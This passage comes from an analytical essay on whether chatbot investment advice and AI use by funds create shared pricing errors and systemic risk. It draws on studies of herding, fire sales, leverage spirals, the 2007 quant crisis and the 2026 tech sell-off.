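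Buying VTI with savings from a bank account, by contrast, spreads money across American companies roughly in proportion to their size, so it has little direct effect on the price of one American company relative to another. It can raise the price of the market as a whole, and arbitrageurs find mispricing of the whole market hard to hedge, as discussed in the earlier section on arbitrage. Because VTI owns only American companies, buying it could also make American shares expensive relative to foreign ones if investors around the world took the same advice.

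Index funds also have a less direct effect. They buy when money arrives, whatever the price, which leaves fewer investors to respond when prices are wrong. We can use the noise-trader model to check whether this outweighs the benefit of having fewer stock-pickers. In the earlier example, a fifth of all investors overestimate next year's price by 1 cent and a third hold index funds. The table shows what happens to that example if another tenth of all investors move to index funds.

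| Who moves to index funds | Noise traders | Index investors | Informed investors | Lasting overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 33% | 47% | 6.0 cents |
| A tenth of all investors, all former noise traders | 10% | 43% | 47% | 3.5 cents |
| A tenth of all investors, all formerly informed | 20% | 43% | 37% | 7.1 cents |

The advice reduces mispricing in the second row and increases it in the third. Baldinger's results look more like the second row, because the least diversified investors improved their portfolios most, and probably few of them were acting as arbitrageurs. So I think the index-fund advice on Mezzi makes individual companies' share prices slightly more accurate, if it affects them at all. I would change my mind if AI advice persuaded professional investors to stop choosing companies too.

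### How far the result extends

Mezzi's users may not be typical. They joined a platform that analyzes all their accounts together, and they asked it about particular investments but also about taxes, retirement and the risk of their whole portfolio. In the tests of AI models, these broader questions led to much more diversified advice than requests for winning shares. The assistant also had data on their holdings, which a general chatbot doesn't have unless the user provides it.

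The largest set of investors' questions comes from China. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1.7 million queries about listed companies on one of the country's biggest AI platforms (the count comes from HEC Paris, where one of the researchers works). Differences between users explained most of the variation in the characteristics of the answers. This suggests that users of the same platform can get quite different advice because they ask differently, which should make their errors less correlated.

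Some common movement remained. Ecker and colleagues found that the combined tone of the answers about a company was correlated with that company's unusual returns on the same day. The answers may have moved the price, or the same news may have moved both. AI use was also associated with more informed trading and lower liquidity, meaning shares were harder to trade without moving the price. Cheng, Lin and Zhao's interpretation of the ChatGPT outages is consistent with this.

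How far AI advice could move US share prices depends partly on how much individuals trade. They accounted for nearly 27% of US share trading in 2025, according to Bloomberg data that Moneyoval cites. In HSBC's survey, 7% of affluent Americans said AI had influenced their last investment decision more than anything else. If AI determined 7% of all individuals' trades, it would drive about 2% of total trading, and some of those orders would cancel out. Spread over thousands of companies, those trades should be hard to detect. But in a small company where individuals do most of the trading, the same advice could account for a large part of a day's orders.

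### AI-written posts

AI can also influence investors who don't use it themselves, because other people use it to write about shares. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared two places where individuals read such writing. Seeking Alpha is a subscription site that pays its authors and has more than 60 editors who review articles before publication. WallStreetBets is a Reddit forum where anyone can post without prior review, and screenshots of very risky bets are part of its culture.

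The researchers collected posts about US companies from June 2022 to December 2024 and ran them through GPTZero, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. In a test on older human posts and LLM-written imitations, it classified 98% correctly. The average estimated probability of AI authorship on Seeking Alpha rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 13.7% in late 2023, then fell after the site began to discourage AI-written articles. On WallStreetBets, it reached 7.1% by the end of 2024.

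Authors on Seeking Alpha used AI more when information was scarce. They were 22% more likely to use it when writing about a company for the first time in six months. Readers' comments on AI-written articles varied about 10% less in tone. The readers seem to have agreed because the articles told them something useful, rather than because they shared a mistake. Very positive AI-written articles preceded a return of 0.35 percentage points over the next week that did not later reverse, and individuals' orders predicted returns better.

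On WallStreetBets, AI use was 44–55% higher after periods of heavy buying by individuals and was unrelated to how much information was available. The tone of AI-written posts strongly predicted the tone of the comments that followed, but this was not the case on Seeking Alpha. Over the next five trading days, trading volume and volatility were higher, and the odds that the share would reach a 21-day high were 18% greater than average, or 44% greater for the most extreme of these highs. Individuals' orders did not become better at predicting returns.

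These results are consistent with AI helping an excited crowd spread its excitement, but they don't establish that the posts caused the price rises. People were already buying before the posts appeared, and a share that has caught the forum's attention may keep rising whoever writes about it. A sharp rise also doesn't prove that the price was wrong. The Robinhood study provides stronger evidence on this point because it tracked prices for a month after the buying and found that they fell.

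Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the contrast between the sites mainly to their different rules and readers. If they are right, a more accurate AI model would do little to calm WallStreetBets, where authors seem to want a persuasive story about a share they already like. Thousands of readers can act on a single post, and their orders will then be correlated even if they use different chatbots or none.

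## Fund holdings and flows: do professionals correct the error or share it?

Individuals do only about a quarter of US share trading. Fund managers and other professionals have enough money to correct most of the mistakes that chatbot users make, but they may make the same mistakes themselves, or their clients may not let them act on what they know. Researchers can partly check which of these happens using Form 13F, the quarterly filing in which large US investment managers must disclose their shareholdings.

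### Institutions traded alike before AI

In *Institutional Herding*, Sias (2004) found that when institutions bought a stock in one quarter, they tended to buy it in the next quarter too. Part of this pattern arises because a fund may spread a large purchase over several months. The rest came from institutions following one another. Institutions also favored stocks that had recently risen, but this explained little of the herding, and Sias concluded that they were most likely inferring information from each other's trades.

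Funds that follow other funds bring prices closer to value if the first buyers were well informed. Russ Wermers found in 1999 that shares that many mutual funds bought at once beat those they sold by about 4% over the next six months, which suggests that the funds were right. But Brown, Wei and Wermers later found that, since the mid-1990s, prices had overshot and then reversed when funds traded together after analysts changed their recommendations. Managers who worried more about their careers were more likely to follow the analysts. An analyst's recommendation is probably the closest precedent for a chatbot's, because many professionals receive the same one on the same day.

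Quarterly holdings can make funds look more alike than they are. Kremer's *Herding of Institutional Traders* (2011) used records of every transaction by financial institutions and found that the less frequent, anonymous data behind most research overstated herding. Large institutions did herd, but mostly unintentionally, for example because they used the same risk measures. Ten banks that all reduce their positions when volatility passes a certain level will sell on the same morning without copying one another.

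### When clients' money decides the trade

A fund manager may have to make a trade they disagree with. If clients withdraw money, the fund has to sell something, and in Shleifer and Vishny's model such forced sales can make a mispricing worse.

Coval and Stafford measured the effect in a 2005 draft of their study of US mutual funds, which covers about 25 years from 1980. For each stock, they counted the funds that bought it while receiving a lot of new money and subtracted those that sold it during heavy withdrawals, meaning more than 5% of the fund's assets in a quarter. They then divided by the number of funds that owned the stock. If 47 funds own it, 11 sell during withdrawals and one buys with new money, the result is (1 − 11)/47, or −21%. They called a result of −15% or lower a fire sale.

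| Who sold | Return relative to the market that quarter | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Many funds with heavy withdrawals | −10.1% | +6.2% |
| Many funds, whether or not they had to | Clear fall | No reversal |
| A few funds with heavy withdrawals | −2.9% | Small reversal |

Coval and Stafford found that in a fire sale, a $100 share fell to about $90 relative to the market and had recovered to only about $95 a year later. When they counted only funds that had lost more than 10% of their assets, the fall was 13.6% and the recovery was 17.5%. Prices did not recover after ordinary selling by many funds, which suggests that those funds had sold for good reasons.

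New money has the opposite effect, because funds that receive a lot of it mostly buy more of what they already own. Coval and Stafford found that shares many funds bought this way later trailed by 0.15–0.64% a month, depending on the method, though not all of these estimates were statistically significant. Dong Lou estimated in *A Flow-Based Explanation for Return Predictability* (2012) that funds put about 62 cents of each new dollar into their existing holdings. Purchases predictable from past flows were followed by higher returns for about a year and lower returns in the years after.

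A chatbot can affect a share's price through these flows without recommending the share to anyone. Suppose it recommends a technology fund with 19% of its money in Nvidia, and users invest $1 billion. If the manager puts 62% of that into existing holdings in the usual proportions, the fund buys about $118 million of Nvidia shares. A manager who thinks Nvidia is too expensive can buy less, but will trail competing funds if Nvidia's price keeps rising.

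Other traders can predict some of these flows. Coval and Stafford calculated that an investor who bought the shares that funds were likely to buy, and shorted those that funds were likely to sell, would have earned 1.1–2.2% a month before costs. About half of that return remained after they adjusted for the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. Informed traders who anticipate a wave of fund buying therefore have a reason to push the price further from value before they push it back.

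### How much of the fall is a mistake?

A fund manager who has to raise cash still chooses which shares to sell, so forced sales may reflect what the manager knows about the companies. *The Information in Fire Sales* finds that managers facing sudden withdrawals were more likely to sell shares that short sellers were already betting against, and that the prices of these shares fell without recovering. Arbitrageurs can't easily tell a manager who needs cash from one who expects bad news, which may be why fire-sale prices stay low for so long.

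In 2020, Malcolm Wardlaw pointed out a different problem with a popular measure of forced selling. The measure takes the shares that funds would have to sell, values them at last quarter's price, and divides by the dollar value of all trading this quarter. Suppose funds have to sell 100,000 shares that were worth $100 each, and a million shares change hands. If the price stays at $100, the measure is $10 million/$100 million, or 10%. If bad news halves the price at the start of the quarter, the measure is $10 million/$50 million, or 20%, even though the funds have to sell the same number of shares. The measure therefore picks out shares that fell for any reason, and correcting it removes much of the apparent effect of forced selling on prices.

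The fire-sale figures avoid this flaw because Coval and Stafford counted funds instead of dollars. But the first criticism still applies, so the 6% recovery is a better guide to the size of the pricing error than the whole 10% fall.

The error can also spread to companies that nobody had to sell. Honkanen and Schmidt (2017), in *Price and Liquidity Spillovers during Fire Sale Episodes*, found that when funds were forced to sell a company's shares, the shares of similar companies also fell and recovered, by about a fifth as much. Mistaken buying of a stock that a chatbot favours may likewise raise the price of its closest competitor, so an arbitrageur who shorts the first and buys the second has a slightly weaker hedge than she expects.

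### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Hedge funds have more freedom than mutual funds, and some used it in the late 1990s to buy shares that were plainly expensive. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel studied hedge funds' 13F filings in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004). The funds had invested heavily in technology shares and reduced their positions in particular companies before those companies' share prices fell. They profited from much of the rise and avoided much of the decline, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory of riding a bubble predicts.

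13F filings omit short positions, so the funds might have hedged their purchases. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found that they also rose and fell with technology shares, which suggests that hedges did not cancel the exposure. Funds that refused to join in could lose business. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management stayed out of technology, lost clients as prices rose, and announced in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked, that it was closing.

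Griffin, Harris and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about institutions in general in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011). Institutions bought more technology shares than individuals did as prices rose. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold and individuals bought even faster. If the shares a chatbot recommends most became a bubble, hedge funds might well buy early and sell to the chatbot's users near the peak.

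Many professionals already own the shares that chatbots favour. According to Axios' *AI is making hedge funds unable to hedge* (2025), smaller hedge funds may be content to ride the rise in AI-related shares, though this ties their returns to the same few companies. Owning these shares isn't evidence that they bought on a model's recommendation. Filings for June and September 2026 could show whether hedge funds again sold early, before the technology sell-off that October and November.

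### How many professionals use AI

Estimates of AI use by professionals vary even more than those for individuals. Estimates at the low end count only funds that openly let AI drive their trading. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) searched hedge funds' strategy descriptions for AI methods that predict prices or generate trading signals. NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), reports that funds using these methods made up 2.7% of the sample in 2023 and managed about $12 billion in 2024.

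In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, a study for Hong Kong's central bank, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) looked at mutual funds and similar funds. They used ChatGPT to read prospectuses in 28 languages and Claude to check its answers, and settled disagreements by hand. Of 87,090 equity funds, 4,827 (5.5%) said they used AI in investment decisions.

At the other extreme, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a trade association's figure that 91% of asset managers use AI or plan to. Because this figure includes managers who only plan to use AI, it is weak evidence about trading.

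Sheng and colleagues inferred hedge funds' use of generative AI from their trades. They had ChatGPT read companies' earnings calls and score 14 expectations, such as whether revenue or employment would rise. For each of 644 hedge fund firms, they tested whether these scores helped explain the firm's trades after allowing for ordinary financial data and analysts' recommendations. By this test, 21% of firms used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and almost 60% in 2024. Of the 33 firms in the sample that took part in a 2025 survey, 70% said they used it for investing.

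The large numbers matter more for a shared bias. A fund whose managers consult ChatGPT before deciding can repeat ChatGPT's mistakes, even if the fund's prospectus doesn't mention AI. But funds that use the same scores don't always make the same trades. Sheng and colleagues ran the test separately for each firm, so a firm that buys when ChatGPT's score indicates higher investment and a firm that sells on the same score both count as users.

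### Signs that AI helps funds correct prices

Some results in the study by Sheng and colleagues suggest that hedge funds using generative AI earned their higher returns by moving prices towards value. Share prices often react too little to earnings news and then drift in the same direction for weeks. When hedge funds that relied more on ChatGPT owned more of a company, its share price moved further in the first two days after earnings news and drifted less over the next 60 trading days.

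The advantage seems to have shrunk as more funds adopted the tools. In 2022, these companies' shares cost more to trade, especially on earnings days, a sign that market makers feared better-informed traders. By 2024, the extra cost had disappeared.

Trades that agreed with the AI signals returned 2.57% a quarter, against 0.35% for those that didn't. Sheng and colleagues derived the signals from how each firm's trades related to the 14 scores, so the comparison doesn't show that a chatbot's plain Buy ratings are worth following. Managers other than hedge funds also adopted AI but had no clear gain. Among hedge funds, greater reliance on AI helped most at firms that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release.

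A professional who bets against everything a chatbot likes would probably lose money. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, asked twelve versions of OpenAI's models, from 2021 to 2025, about the outlook for roughly 7,000 US companies. Higher scores were associated with better returns over the next month and with later upgrades by analysts. The link with returns generally grew stronger over longer periods, whereas price gains from a brief wave of mistaken buying should reverse. Buying by AI users could have contributed to the returns, but it less easily explains why the companies' later business results also tended to be better.

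Profits from such signals fade when many funds trade on them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes work by Didisheim and colleagues on a trading strategy that reads the news with language models. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, the return above a safe asset divided by the volatility, peaked near 4.5 and drifted down to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. Didisheim and colleagues attribute the decline to other managers using similar tools. The AI-driven hedge funds studied by Chen, Sialm and Xu beat others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017 but had no measurable advantage afterwards. In both cases, competition seems to have removed mispricings that the first users could exploit.

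Professionals may be quickest to correct errors that soon become apparent. Huang and You (2026) argue that AI gives managers a reason to spend less time on long-term analysis. A manager who correctly predicts next quarter's earnings can profit within weeks, while one who makes a correct two-year forecast is exposed to many other shocks before profiting from it. If AI makes short-term work easier, fewer people may look for the slow mispricings that outage studies also can't detect.

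### Do funds that use AI trade alike?

Leung and colleagues compared 2,698 AI-driven funds with 2,374 similar funds that didn't disclose AI use, from January 2022 to June 2024. When the other AI-driven funds increased their combined holdings of an asset by 10%, a typical AI-driven fund increased its own by about 1.8%. The figure for the comparison funds was 1.4%. For shares and other risky assets, the two figures were closer, at 2.6% and 2.3%.

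How similarly the funds traded depended more on what they used AI for than on whether they used it. Most of the AI-driven funds used AI to estimate what assets were worth, and some used it to gauge market sentiment. Funds that shared one of these purposes traded alike, while funds with different purposes mostly traded independently or in opposite directions.

| Behaviour in the most volatile quarter of months | Change in risky holdings |
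|---|---|
| Funds using AI to value assets | +2% |
| Funds using AI to read market mood | −11% |
| Funds without AI | −2% |

The first row is what we would hope to see from arbitrageurs, who buy when frightened investors sell. Leung and colleagues found that the results for both kinds of AI fund kept the same direction under two other measures of market stress. But the volatile months mostly came from one episode, the rise in US interest rates in 2022, and most of these funds probably used older forms of machine learning rather than a chatbot. Fund companies also often run several nearly identical funds. The researchers matched funds by age, size and investment focus but not by manager, so some of the extra similarity may come from one team running many funds.

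Chen, Sialm and Xu found the opposite for hedge funds. The average correlation between two AI-driven funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy. At these correlations, by the formula for effective voters, a hundred AI-driven funds would be as diverse as about 32 independent funds, and a hundred of the other funds would be as diverse as about eight.

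I would put little weight on this difference yet, because the result reversed between drafts of the study. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), an earlier draft, reported that AI funds moved together *more* than others. The later version compares funds within the same strategy category, which could explain the change. These funds also mostly trade broad, liquid instruments, so even a firm result would be weak evidence about who corrects the price of a single company.

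Meng and Chen report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but this figure comes from a simulation calibrated to 13F filings, not from measured holdings. In their model, a trading signal loses half its value in ln 2/(θ + δ) months, where θ is its natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay from AI traders using it. With θ = 0.012, that takes about 58 months without AI and about 18 months when 70% of institutions use it. If the signal reflects a real mispricing, faster decay means the price is corrected sooner. But the AI traders in the model also share some noise, and trading on that noise would create new pricing errors.

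### The same model with a fund's own data

A hedge fund can give a public model its own data, write custom instructions for it or train it further, and any of these could make the fund's conclusions less like everyone else's. CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that firms with proprietary models and exclusive data will keep an advantage for this reason.

How much this helps depends on the weight the public model still carries. Suppose each fund averages the model's valuation with one from its own analysts, both equally accurate, and the analysts' errors are unrelated to the model's and to those of other funds' analysts. If the model has weight m, the correlation between two funds' errors is

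m²/(m² + (1 − m)²)

At m = 0.75 the correlation is 0.9, at 0.5 it is 0.5, and at 0.25 it is only 0.1. A fund that relies on the model for a quarter of its judgement is nearly independent of the others. But the model's error doesn't average out across funds. If every fund gives the model half the weight, a $2 overvaluation by the model still leaves their average estimate $1 too high.

Few funds seem to have developed their own models. In the survey by Sheng and colleagues, about 15% had trained or fine-tuned one, and over 70% found it at least moderately challenging to have the necessary expertise in-house. Among the funds that used generative AI, 91% used it to process text and data, and 65% to improve investment decisions. Processing text carries less risk of a shared valuation error than using AI for investment decisions. These figures are rough because the survey had so few respondents.

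Funds with separately trained models may still reach the same view if they give those models the same brokers' research. In the *Fin-Bias* tests, recommendations from leading commercial models generally matched analysts' ratings 80–90% of the time or slightly more, even when the researchers had removed the ratings from the reports.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies measures whether funds that use LLMs hold more similar portfolios than they did before, or whether they sell what individual chatbot users buy. There is some reason to worry that they don't. The hedge funds that Sheng and colleagues studied traded on ChatGPT's reading of earnings calls, and the ChatGPT outage research found individuals doing much the same. If the model misreads a call, both groups could make the same mistaken trade.

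Much of the necessary data already exists. Researchers could take each fund's 13F holdings and subtract the weights of a market index, because two funds that both copy the index would otherwise look alike for reasons unrelated to AI. What remains are the fund's active bets, a and b for two funds, and their similarity is

Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

If one fund holds 5 percentage points more Nvidia than the index and 5 less Apple, and another holds 5 more Nvidia and 5 less Exxon, their similarity is 25/50 = 0.5. The test would be whether this number rises more for two funds after they start using the same model than it does for similar funds that haven't.

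Researchers could compare funds' 13F holdings with a daily archive of chatbot recommendations, such as the one Carlin and colleagues began in 2025. Funds that share the bias would add to their holdings of the chatbot's top recommendations as individuals bought them, and funds that correct it would reduce theirs. The best time to check would be just after an update changed the recommendations. Since 13F filings omit short sales and give only one snapshot a quarter, the researchers would also need stock-lending records or a regulator's transaction data like Kremer's.

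## From mispricing to systemic risk

A share can stay mispriced for years and harm only the people who trade it. Palm's shares were far too expensive for weeks in 2000, and no bank failed when their price came down. Systemic risk is the risk that losses or forced selling spread until the financial system no longer properly handles payments, lending and trading. A pricing error is much more likely to lead to this if investors have borrowed against the shares, the shares are hard to sell quickly, and something makes many investors sell at once.

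### How borrowing turns a loss into selling

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. Its leverage, L, meaning its assets divided by its own money, is 4. If the shares fall 5%, the fund loses $20. It now has $380 of shares and $80 of its own money, so its leverage has risen to 4.75. If its lender insists on 4, it has to sell $60 of shares and repay part of the loan. In general,

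forced sale = (L − 1) × loss

An investor with no debt has a leverage of 1, so a loss doesn't force them to sell anything.

The fund's sale pushes the price down again. Let M be the fall in the company's total value for each dollar of shares sold, and w the fraction of the company that leveraged funds own. Each dollar these funds lose makes them sell L − 1 dollars of shares. That takes M(L − 1) off the company's value, and the funds bear a fraction w of this new loss. If (L − 1)Mw is below 1, the rounds of losses add up to

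total loss = first loss / [1 − (L − 1)Mw]

The table starts with bad news that lowers a share's price by 2%.

| Leverage, L | Price impact, M | Fraction owned by leveraged funds, w | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 1 | 10% | 6.7% |

The formula slightly overstates the later rounds of selling, because the funds own fewer shares after each sale. If (L − 1)Mw reaches 1, the selling stops only when new buyers arrive or the funds run out of shares. With a leverage of 8 and a price impact of 1, (L − 1)Mw reaches 1 when leveraged funds own about 14% of the company.

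AI models could increase w by leading many leveraged funds into the same shares, and could also cause the first fall. But the damage also depends on how much investors have borrowed, so a bias that is harmless one year may be dangerous the next. The Bank of England found in July 2026 that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly since December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026).

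### August 2007

The closest precedent is a week in August 2007 when hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost large sums, even though the rest of the stock market was rising at first. The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, tried to reconstruct the episode by simulating a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and shorted an equal amount of those that had done better.

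In 1998 this strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day before trading costs. As more money went into similar strategies, the average fell to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. Matching the 1998 return took leverage of about 9:1 by 2007, up from 2:1. (Khandani and Lo add long and short positions together, so 8:1 means $4 of shares owned and $4 sold short for each dollar of the fund's own money.)

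| Day | S&P 500 | Strategy without extra leverage | Strategy at 8:1 | What remains of $100 at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | +0.6% | −1.2% | −4.6% | $95 |
| Wednesday, August 8 | +1.4% | −2.8% | −11.3% | $85 |
| Thursday, August 9 | −3.0% | −2.9% | −11.4% | $75 |
| Friday, August 10 | 0.0% | +5.9% | +23.7% | $93 |

Khandani and Lo think that a large fund or a bank's trading desk needed cash quickly, perhaps because it had lost money on mortgages, and sold shares because they were easy to sell. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had shorted. These funds then cut their own positions, which spread the losses further. A fund that held on until Friday recovered most of its money, but one that halved its positions on Thursday evening ended the week with $84 of every $100 it had started with.

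Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account, since prices would probably not have recovered if the funds had been wrong about the shares' value. But Khandani and Lo had only indirect evidence and called their explanation tentative. A follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008), used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had started in July and that market makers made matters worse by committing less money from August 8.

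This could happen without a shared mistake because the funds' portfolios overlapped. They had studied the same historical data, and many used the same few commercial risk programs. AI models could therefore expose leveraged funds to a joint loss even when their advice is good. Returns from AI-based signals have already shrunk as more funds have adopted them, much as profits declined before 2007. If those funds borrow more to make up the difference, they will repeat what the earlier funds did.

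The comparison is a poor fit for households that invest their savings without borrowing. They may still panic after a loss, but nobody can force them to sell, so they can wait. They also don't all check their accounts at the same time.

But some households do borrow. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) lists rising leverage among individual investors among the concerns regulators raised in August. Others own leveraged funds, which borrow on their behalf. A fund that promises twice the daily return of an index has a leverage of 2, so by the formula above it must sell a dollar of shares for each dollar it loses, even if its investors do nothing.

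### Four ways AI could start the selling

A model update could advise people to sell what the previous version told them to buy. In an earlier example, a million chatbot users put $5 billion into a company worth $100 billion. Suppose a tenth of them consult the new version in its first week, and 36% of those follow its advice to sell, the rate at which users of the Mezzi platform acted on recommendations to buy. They sell $180 million of shares, which lowers the price by about 0.2% if each dollar sold takes a dollar off the company's value. The other users ask later or never, so the selling is spread over months. Changes to Mezzi's system prompt did shift what users bought within weeks, but didn't make them sell everything they owned.

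Trading was calmer than usual when ChatGPT was down, so the loss of advice alone seems unlikely to cause a crash. But those outages happened in ordinary markets and mostly affected people who could do without the service for an afternoon. An outage during a crash could be worse if market makers or risk managers relied on the same model and stopped trading until it came back, because the withdrawal of market makers added to the losses in 2007. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) also warns that many firms could be unable to make urgent payments if the model they depend on is unavailable. It cites the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which temporarily interrupted banking and payment services, as an indication of what could happen.

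In the simulation by Ross and colleagues, false commentary that reached every trader drove the price far from value. False news has also moved real markets. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 1% within minutes. It recovered just as quickly, because anyone in Washington could see that the report was false. Forged financial statements would take longer to expose, and models that had processed them might keep repeating the false figures after a correction.

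**Agents that trade without asking.** If software agents managed all one million accounts in the example and traded on the day of the update, they would sell $5 billion of shares and the price would fall 5%. With agents, there is no delay before people ask the AI for advice and no chance that they ignore it. An agent can also make the other triggers worse by selling on a false report before a person has read it. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

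### What official bodies have found

Most official warnings about AI and herding are based on interviews and on reasoning about what could happen. According to the Bank of England, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) asked people in the industry about generative AI for its October 2024 report, the risk they cited most was herding and market concentration. They were describing a worry they hadn't measured.

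In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the financial system for the G20 governments, named dependence on a few outside suppliers as a key vulnerability. Its 2025 report drew on a survey of its members, interviews and public information, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). According to Insurance Journal (2025), the FSB warned that institutions could behave like a herd if too many of them used the same models and specialised hardware. This prediction is plausible, and the report was mainly about how authorities might collect the data to check it.

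In April 2025 the Bank of England set out two possible scenarios in more detail. In the first, firms that use the same few models or data sets take similar positions, and a shock then forces those with borrowed money to sell at the same time. In the second, a flaw in a widely used model leads many banks to misjudge the same risks and lend too cheaply, much as lenders collectively mispriced risk before 2008. The Bank said AI could also help, for example by warning leveraged firms of their risks before prices fall.

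A December 2025 report by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors such risks in the European Union, links features of AI to known sources of systemic risk and considers how regulation and supervision could address them (ESRB, 2025). In a shorter version, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) discuss these risks alongside potential benefits such as better risk management.

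In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found "little evidence" that existing uses of advanced AI posed a systemic risk. According to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), there was also little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment, partly because they found its behaviour too hard to explain and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

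That seems to conflict with the estimate by Sheng and colleagues that almost 60% of hedge fund firms used generative AI in 2024. The two probably measure different things, and they cover firms in different countries. A regulator could reasonably leave out an analyst who only reads ChatGPT's summary of an earnings call, but the analyst can still pick up the model's bias. The committee's finding is therefore much less reassuring about shared errors than about autonomous trading. It also covers only financial firms, not people who ask a chatbot at home.

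The record of the same meeting describes a real case of leveraged funds selling together, in which AI played no role. After war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States, some hedge funds abandoned shared bets on government bonds. They cut their net borrowing against British bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. This amplified the rise in yields, but markets kept working. Similar positions and borrowed money therefore need not lead to a breakdown if there are enough buyers.

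Later statements in 2026 have mostly been about other dangers. The ESRB's July report on the most advanced models concerned cyberattacks, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*. The warning about AI that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, sent to the G20 in August was also mainly about cyberattacks, according to Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026). In November, the Bank of England returned to the subject of trading and warned that agents reacting to similar information could amplify volatility and make cash harder to raise, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

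Actual measurements may come from *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements and two central banks are observing LLM-based portfolio managers in a simulated market. The project began in June and is meant to help central banks study such behaviour. Like earlier simulations, it will depend on its designers' assumptions.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Many portfolios hold the same AI companies, and many investors take advice from the same AI models. People often merge these two risks. A retired teacher with an index fund is exposed to the first even if she has never used a chatbot, while someone who follows a chatbot's advice to buy government bonds is exposed only to the second.

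The sell-off of October and November, in which chip shares lost about a quarter of their value, was a clear case of the first. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its peak. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (Reuters, 2026) reports that during the day an index of chip makers was down as much as 11.2%, Nvidia was down 9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq-100 were on course to lose over $2 trillion in value.

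The reported causes concerned the AI business. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, points to the midterm elections two days earlier, in which voters rejected data centres. Reuters reports that UBS analysts estimated construction pauses could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, and that investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also cites concern about new regulation.

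None of these reports attributes the sell-off to AI advice, and no study so far links the two. The lack of any mention in news reports is only weak evidence that AI advice played no part, because journalists can't see which sellers had consulted a chatbot. The tests of AI models are somewhat more informative. At least one popular model kept recommending technology shares as they fell, so people who followed its advice were more likely to be buying than selling.

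Later price movements also look different from those in 2007, when prices recovered most of their losses in a day. On December 4, after another drop, the Nasdaq Composite was slightly below its November 5 close. That fits a lasting change in what investors expect AI companies to earn better than a brief wave of forced sales. Forced selling could still have contributed, since prices can take more than a year to recover from a fire sale.

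The two risks can add up in one person's account. The portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected from AI models had a beta of 1.6, so on a day when the market falls 4.4% they should lose about 7%. Such advice gives people more of the market exposure they already get from an index fund.

AI companies' debts are probably a greater danger to the financial system than AI investment advice or a fall in the companies' share prices. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If those companies couldn't repay, lenders would bear the losses, whether or not AI had advised the companies' shareholders.

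### What regulators could do

The least controversial proposal is to monitor how far finance depends on a few AI providers. If a regulator knows that 40 funds and three brokers use the same model, it knows where to look after an outage or a strange market move. But a list of suppliers doesn't show how similarly their customers trade, and it misses people who use a chatbot directly. Much of the current monitoring consists of surveys, such as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth it has conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*, the FSB has completed 12 sound practices for institutions that adopt AI, but it can't make law.

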